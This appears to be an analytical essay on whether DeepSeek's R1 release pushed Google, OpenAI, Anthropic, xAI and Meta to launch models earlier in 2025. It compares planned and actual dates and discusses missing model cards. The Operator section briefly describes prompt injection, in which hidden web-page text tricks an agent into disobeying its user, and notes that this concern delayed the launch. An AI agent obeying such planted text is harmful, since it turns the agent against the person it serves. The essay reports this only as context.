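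Even Flash Thinking's release in the Gemini app was not especially fast. Google had put the experimental 2.0 Flash in the app on the day it came out, and it gave subscribers 2.0 Experimental Advanced 11 days after developers could try it. The updated Flash Thinking reached the app 15 days after developers got it, and 48 days after the first version came out. R1 may have brought the app release forward, but Google does not appear to have announced a planned date to compare it with.

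### Which rival Google was chasing

Google sped up its releases in this period, and some journalists linked this to China. Parisi (2025) wrote in *Google Adds Gemini Flash Thinking to Search, Maps and More* on 7 February that Google had begun a "flurry of AI activity following the recent collection of Chinese AI releases". "Following" may mean only "after", and the flurry included the launches Google had promised for January.

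The best evidence of urgency after R1 is a memo that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sent to the Gemini team in late February. Brin wrote that "competition has accelerated immensely" and that Google would have to "turbocharge our efforts", according to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*. He also recommended working 60 hours a week, which he called the "sweet spot" for productivity, Fortune reported. Brin may well have had DeepSeek in mind, among others, a month after the market shock, but he did not name it in the passages these outlets quoted.

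Google's leaders were urging staff to hurry before R1, in much the same language as Brin's later memo. At a staff meeting on 18 December, Pichai said that Google needed to "move faster as a company" and that the Gemini app had a gap to close in 2025. Hassabis promised that Gemini would get a "turbo charge", almost the same word that Brin used ten weeks later. Ma (2024) described the meeting in *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and ‘stay scrappy’*, drawing on a CNBC report based on leaked audio. The rivals he mentioned were OpenAI and the search company Perplexity.

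When asked about DeepSeek on Alphabet's earnings call on 4 February, Pichai called DeepSeek's staff a "tremendous team" but said that Google's Flash models were more efficient, according to CRN's *Google Q4 2024 Earnings*. At a staff meeting in Paris the following week, Pichai read out a question about what Google could learn from DeepSeek's success. Hassabis replied that some of DeepSeek's claims were "exaggerated", that its team was the best he had seen come out of China, and that Google was "very calm and confident in our strategy", according to NBC Philadelphia's *Google AI chief tells employees company has 'all the ingredients'*.

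Pichai was speaking to investors and Hassabis was reassuring staff, so both had reason to play down any alarm. But none of the reported remarks mentions a change of schedule, and if DeepSeek had led Google to shorten its deadlines, the Paris meeting would have been a natural place to explain this to the staff who had to meet them.

Later accounts trace Google's faster pace to OpenAI. *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on an interview in which Hassabis said the wake-up call came in 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Google merged its two AI research groups that year, partly because it lacked the computing power for two leading-edge projects. Hassabis said the company had since recovered the "shipping culture" it had 10 to 15 years earlier.

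Kantrowitz (2025), in *How Google Pulled Off Its Stunning, Rapid-Fire AI Turnaround*, gave a more detailed explanation based on unnamed sources, including a Google employee. Pichai gave DeepMind more power over other divisions, and hundreds of engineers moved from Search to DeepMind. The search team dropped many of its reviews, and Pichai added six-week sprints for launching products. Neither Lichtenberg nor Kantrowitz mentions DeepSeek. They were explaining a recovery that took years, so they might have left out an event that moved one launch by a week.

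Google's rivalry with OpenAI accounts for the general pace of releases, but not for why a model came out in one week rather than the next. Given Google's January target and the withdrawn release note, R1 could have made little difference to the timing of Gemini 2.0. It could have had more effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had not given a date for that model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, 64 days after R1 and 48 days after 2.0 Pro. The new model reasons before answering by default, according to *Google Gemini更新日志* (2025), a Chinese repost of Google's changelog. When Google launched 2.0 Pro on 5 February, it mentioned further updates to the 2.0 family but no successor.

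The clearest sign of haste is that Google launched 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety testing. Google had promised to disclose such information at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published one, according to Fortune (2025). By then Google had already moved the model from experimental release to public preview.

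The card was six pages long when it appeared. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and wrote that companies were rushing their models to market. Google denied that it had broken its commitments and said that a fuller technical report would come with the final version. Google may simply have decided that an early release did not need a card. Even if it was in a hurry, the card's initial absence does not show which competitor it was worried about.

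Pichai came closest to saying when Google would have released 2.5 Pro under its old practice. At I/O, Google's annual developer conference, on 20 May 2025, he said that the company used to save its best models for the event but was now just as likely to release one "on a Tuesday in March". He added that Google was "shipping faster than ever" (Pichai, 2025, *Google I/O 2025*). Under the old practice, 2.5 Pro would have come out at I/O, eight weeks later than it did.

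Google had stopped saving new models for the conference before R1 appeared, so those eight weeks don't measure R1's effect. It introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 and released 2.0 Flash that December, neither at the conference. Pichai attributed the change to "our Gemini era" and a wish to get models to people as soon as possible, and he did not name a competitor. R1 could still have brought 2.5 Pro forward, but Google has not said what release date it was planning before 20 January.

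## Other launches from January to April 2025

Google never published a planned release date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some other companies also kept their early 2025 plans private. For several launches, though, the actual release date can be compared with a promise or leak from before 20 January.

| Launch | Timing promised or reported before R1 | Release in 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January | 23 January | None |
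| Deep research | None | 2 February | Unknown |
| Grok 3 | End of 2024 | 17 February | 48 days late |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 24 February | Unknown |
| GPT-4.5 | Early 2025 | 27 February | None |
| Llama 4 | Early 2025, smaller models first | 5 April | Late, or only just in time |
| o3 | "Shortly after" o3-mini | 16 April | 75 days after o3-mini |

### Operator

Operator is the best documented case, because OpenAI's internal schedule leaked. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Nears Launch of AI Agent Tool to Automate Tasks for Users* (2024) reported that OpenAI's leaders told staff at a meeting on 13 November 2024 that they would release Operator in January, both as a research preview and through the company's developer service. The meeting was a week before DeepSeek released R1-Lite and 68 days before it released R1, so no reasoning model from DeepSeek can have influenced the plan. OpenAI released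 the preview on 23 January.

It kept only part of the plan, because OpenAI told developers only that they would get the underlying model "soon".

On 7 January The Decoder relayed a report by The Information that the launch might come that month, after a delay over prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into disobeying its user. OpenAI had a particular reason to be careful, because Wojciech Zaremba, one of its co-founders, had recently criticised Anthropic for releasing a similar agent without proper safeguards. A further delay into February was therefore possible, and R1 could in principle have persuaded managers to stop waiting.

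But most of the preparation must have come before R1. OpenAI launched Operator with partners including DoorDash, Instacart and OpenTable, and published endorsements from an Instacart executive and an official of the City of Stockton in California. It would have struggled to arrange all that in the three days after R1's release. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published on launch day, describes safety work that included attacks by outside testers. On 22 January, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* already described the task categories users would see. OpenAI had decided in November to launch Operator in January, so if R1 affected the date at all, it shifted it by only a few days.

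In the week R1 came out, OpenAI's Kevin Weil told the Wall Street Journal at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the company would launch its first agents in the first quarter of 2025, according to BlockTempo (2025), a Taiwanese news site. Operator came out that same week, so Weil presumably knew the date and preferred to leave room. We can therefore infer very little about the schedule staff were following from the fact that a launch fell within an announced quarter.

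### Deep research

Deep research is the ChatGPT tool that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. OpenAI had not announced it before R1, but on 13 January the company published a policy paper saying that Altman would hold a gathering in Washington on 30 January to "preview the state of AI advancement" (OpenAI, 2025). On 19 January, the day before R1, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that a leading company, possibly OpenAI, would announce a breakthrough in AI agents "in coming weeks". An unnamed insider told Axios that the new systems would be able "to do deep research at a scale and scope we haven't seen". The insider may have been hinting at the product's name or just using ordinary words.

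Axios (2025) reported on the day of the Washington meeting that Weil was due to demonstrate capabilities OpenAI planned to introduce in the first quarter. Deep research was one of them. According to a New York Times article carried by Deccan Herald, Weil had the tool prepare a Senate staff member for an imaginary hearing on Albert Einstein's nomination as energy secretary. OpenAI released deep research to Pro subscribers on Sunday 2 February.

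OpenAI had thus fixed the date of the demonstration at least a week before R1, and the public launch came three days after the demonstration. The policy paper did not name any products, so managers could still have decided after 20 January to show this one, but they could not have built it in that time. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, recorded about three weeks after the launch, Isa Fulford said work had begun around a year earlier, when OpenAI saw how well its reasoning methods did in mathematics and science and decided to try them on web browsing. She had been using the model herself for months.

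The Current's newsletter *OpenAI Introduces Deep Research* nonetheless said, without citing a source, that OpenAI had "likely moved up" the launch "a bit" because of the excitement over DeepSeek. When the podcast hosts asked how the product came about, neither Fulford nor her colleague Josh Tobin mentioned a change of date. They had no particular reason to bring one up while promoting a successful product, so their silence is only weak evidence that the date didn't change.

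Another possible explanation for the launch date is OpenAI's trip to Tokyo. Prothom Alo's *OpenAI announces new ‘deep research’ tool for ChatGPT*, an article from the news agency AFP, reported that OpenAI unveiled the tool ahead of high-level meetings there. Fulford said that her team was in Japan for the launch. The trip would explain why OpenAI launched a major product on a Sunday, since it was already Monday in Tokyo. If the company had arranged the trip before 20 January and wanted something new to show there, R1 may not have affected the date.

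OpenAI's handling of safety information is better evidence of haste. Operator and o3-mini both had a system card on launch day, but deep research did not. On 3 February, the day after deep research launched, OpenAI added a note to its announcement saying that it had tested the early version of o3 behind the tool, had rated it medium risk, and would publish a system card when it gave Plus subscribers access. In the card, OpenAI said that it had used the time before this wider release for further human and automated testing of selected risks.

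Operator had a system card even though it went to a similarly small group, so deep research's limited release, to Pro subscribers with 100 queries a month, doesn't easily explain why it had none. The difference is what one would expect if managers had launched deep research before the safety team finished writing up its work. The tool was also missing from OpenAI's mobile and desktop apps at first, and the company warned of small formatting errors, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI often launches products in that state.

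OpenAI was clearly thinking about DeepSeek when it prepared its announcement of deep research. It reported that deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, and that R1 scored 9.4%, although R1 had attempted only the questions without images and could not search the web. OpenAI must have finished that comparison after R1's release on 20 January. The comparison shows how the company wanted customers to see the product, but a marketing team could have added R1 to a chart without any change to the launch date.

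Weil's demonstration covered products planned for the first quarter, so OpenAI could have brought deep research forward by at most 57 days, from 31 March. A much smaller change is more plausible, because the tool was ready to show to officials on 30 January. Of the launches that followed Altman's promise to "pull up some releases", this one fits that promise best. The model already existed, OpenAI had not announced a date, and the company released the tool six days after the post, with the tool's safety documents unfinished. However, nobody who worked on it has said that the date changed.

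### GPT-4.5

OpenAI had much less scope to release GPT-4.5 early. In October 2024 The Verge reported that the company would launch the model, then known internally as Orion, in December. Altman called this fake news, and a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI would not release Orion that year, according to The Decoder (2024).

A November Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV, gave a more believable timetable. OpenAI had finished an initial round of training Orion in September, but the model had not performed as well as the company hoped, especially on unfamiliar coding questions. Staff were spending months on post-training, which uses human feedback to improve a model's answers and tone. One person familiar with the work said OpenAI was unlikely to release Orion before early 2025.

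OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, a little over five months after its first round of training. The company had planned a similar interval for GPT-4, so the final stage of work on GPT-4.5 was not unusually short by OpenAI's standards. The leaked release window was wide enough that OpenAI could have moved the date by several weeks and still fallen within it, but the company did not skip the months of preparation that Bloomberg's sources had described.

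Altman first publicly confirmed on 12 February that OpenAI would ship GPT-4.5 next, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). He said it would be the company's last model without a chain of thought. Asked when GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would come, he replied "weeks / months". GPT-4.5 arrived 15 days later. He posted more than three weeks after R1's release, so we can't tell from his answer what OpenAI had been planning before R1.

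GPT-4.5 would also have been an odd response to DeepSeek's R1, a cheap reasoning model, because it was expensive and was not a reasoning model. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that many early users found it worse than R1 at mathematics, coding and logic, and Altman warned that it would not "crush benchmarks". OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, or roughly 70 to 140 times the price of R1.

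OpenAI may have had a different reason to hurry with GPT-4.5. As reasoning models improved, a large non-reasoning model looked more dated every month, so OpenAI had an interest in releasing it soon or not at all. R1 added to this pressure, but so did OpenAI's own o1 and o3-mini.

Kahn's account contains some signs of a rushed launch. OpenAI at first gave GPT-4.5 only to Pro subscribers and developers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, and Altman said other subscribers would get it the following week. OpenAI could have waited until then to launch. It also wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", then deleted the line within hours. But if a competitor prompted the rush, it may have been Anthropic, which had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days earlier. Claude was ahead of GPT-4.5 in benchmark scores that users posted.

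Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had intended Orion to be GPT-5. Changing the name may have brought the release forward more than any rival did, because OpenAI no longer had to wait for a model good enough to be called GPT-5. Nobody has said publicly when the company decided to change it. If it did so after 20 January, R1 may have played a part. But Bloomberg's sources had described the disappointing results in November, so managers already had good reason to lower expectations.

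### The full o3

Altman had promised o3 "shortly after" o3-mini. According to BlockTempo, Weil said at Davos that o3 would come out in February or March if all went well. He spoke only a day or so after R1's release, so he was probably describing plans OpenAI already had.

The Manifold market *When will OpenAI's o3 model release to ChatGPT Plus users?* also provides an independent forecast for o3 from before R1. Its prices on 17 January implied an 8% chance of release before February, 42% before April and 66% before June. That is about a 34% chance of release in February or March, the window Weil gave a few days later, and a 58% chance of a later release or none.

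These prices give a rough estimate of the counterfactual date. Traders put the chance that Plus subscribers would have o3 at 42% by the start of April and 66% by the start of June. If the chance rose evenly over those 61 days, it reached 50% after about 20 days, around 21 April.

OpenAI released it on 16 April, five days before that midpoint. On the same assumption, traders had put the chance of a release by 16 April at about 48%.

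OpenAI released o3 almost exactly when people had expected before they knew about R1, but the forecast was too uncertain to rule out an effect. If OpenAI had instead released o3 six weeks later, on 28 May, that would not have looked surprising either, because traders had given about a 64% chance of a release by then. The market was also small, and some traders thought o3 would cost too much to run to be offered in a $20 subscription. One commenter saw little reason for OpenAI to increase the computing power behind the released version, because Google and Anthropic were probably about a year from matching o3. That reasoning left out competition like R1, which arrived three days later.

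After R1, OpenAI seems to have delayed o3 rather than sped it up. On 31 January Altman still expected to release o3 within a few months, but on 12 February he cancelled it as a separate product. He wrote that OpenAI would instead build o3 into GPT-5 because its range of models had become too complicated and it wanted AI to "just work" for people.

TweakTown's *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3, shortly after de-hyping 'superintelligence' claims* mentioned speculation that DeepSeek's arrival was part of the reason for the cancellation. The timing makes this possible, since Altman changed his mind within 12 days, when OpenAI was probably on alert over DeepSeek and may have been putting other work aside. But he had another reason that was sufficient by itself, and TweakTown named nobody who knew why OpenAI cancelled the release.

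On 4 April, Sam Altman reversed the plan not to release o3 separately. He said OpenAI would release o3 and o4-mini "after all, probably in a couple of weeks", and GPT-5 a few months later. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* (2025) quoted his reasons: OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had thought, combining everything had proved harder than expected, and the company wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini 12 days later, in line with his estimate.

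None of those reasons involved a competitor. If a competitor did influence him, it was more likely Google than DeepSeek, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out ten days before the post and R1 eleven weeks before. Delaying GPT-5 would also have left OpenAI without a strong new reasoning model for months, so it had good reason to release a finished one regardless of what its rivals were doing.

OpenAI released o3 16 days after the window Weil had given, so it cannot have been among the releases Altman pulled up unless OpenAI had privately expected it even later than April. As for o4-mini, Weil said at Davos that OpenAI had already started training a successor to o3, which BlockTempo guessed was o4. If that guess is right, work on o4 began before R1's release.

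### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, 35 days after R1. Kahn described it as the first model to combine the quick answers of an ordinary chat model with the slower work of a reasoning model. Anthropic had not announced the model before R1 and gave no release date in advance, so nobody can say whether R1 sped up the release.

Anthropic's last public release target was for a different model, Claude 3.5 Opus, which its website had said would arrive in 2024. By October outsiders had noticed that the wording was gone, and in November Dario Amodei, the chief executive, repeatedly declined to give a timetable, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. People familiar with the matter said that Opus had improved on its predecessor by less than its size and cost warranted. Anthropic therefore had a reason to want a successful launch in early 2025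 whether or not DeepSeek existed. It also had a reason to avoid promising dates, so outsiders have no target date to compare with the actual launch.

xAI did have a target for Grok 3, and had missed it before R1 appeared. In July 2024 Elon Musk wrote on X that the model would come at the end of the year. In early January 2025 he said that its main training run had finished and that it was coming soon. xAI launched it on 17 February, 48 days after the end of 2024.

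By 20 January, Grok 3 was already 20 days overdue and xAI was in the last stages of preparing it. A company in that position will usually launch as soon as it can. R1 could have shortened the remaining weeks, but measuring the effect would require the launch date xAI's staff expected in mid-January, which Musk did not give. R1 could most easily have affected the early reasoning mode included in the launch, which xAI might otherwise have added later. There is no earlier plan for that feature to compare with the launch.

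### Llama 4 and the opposite effect

R1 may have slowed Meta down. Meta's Llama models were also open, so R1 competed with them more directly than with ChatGPT. OpenAI stood to gain from quickly releasing a finished model if it was better than R1, but if Meta's finished model was worse, a quick release would have invited an embarrassing comparison, so its engineers had reason to improve it first.

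Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that he expected the smaller Llama 4 models to be ready first, early in 2025. Meta released the first two on Saturday 5 April, later than most people would have taken "early in 2025" to mean.

Some evidence connects Llama 4's delay to DeepSeek. The Information reported in late January that Meta had set up groups of engineers to study DeepSeek's models. On 29 January Zuckerberg told investors that DeepSeek had done some new things that Meta was still digesting and hoped to use in its own systems. In early April, The Information reported that Meta had delayed Llama 4 at least twice, partly because it had fallen short of the company's expectations in reasoning and mathematics, both strengths of R1.

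But Meta may have run into a problem that other companies had already faced before R1. Bloomberg's sources had described similarly disappointing results with OpenAI's Orion, Claude 3.5 Opus and a forthcoming version of Gemini, and two of those three companies had let a release date slip or postponed a launch. Zuckerberg also said on 29 January that the smallest Llama 4 model had finished its main training run, so Meta had done at least part of the work before it could learn much from R1. The two models released in April were not reasoning models, so if Meta reworked Llama 4 because of DeepSeek, it did not give them the reasoning ability that had made R1 famous.

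The two explanations are compatible. R1 may have raised the score that Meta's managers considered good enough for an open model. The same model could then have met Meta's "expectations" in December and missed them in February. Meta's internal benchmark targets from before and after 20 January would show whether this happened, but the company has not published them. On the public evidence, it is plausible that R1 partly caused a delay to Llama 4, and less plausible that it led to an earlier release.

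### Microsoft and R1 itself

Microsoft responded to R1 by offering DeepSeek's models to its own customers. By 30 January, ten days after the release, they were available through its cloud service Azure and its programming site GitHub, and Microsoft planned to let them run on some of its personal computers, according to the same edition of Axios that covered Weil's demonstration.

Microsoft could not have offered R1 if the model had not existed. The speed of the launch is also weak evidence about the company's own models, because Microsoft did not have to train anything. It needed to check R1, find computers to run it and add it to a catalogue that already included other companies' models.

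The launch was awkward for OpenAI because Microsoft was its main partner. Axios reported that OpenAI was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models, against OpenAI's terms. Microsoft offered R1 anyway, presumably because customers wanted it and could get it elsewhere.
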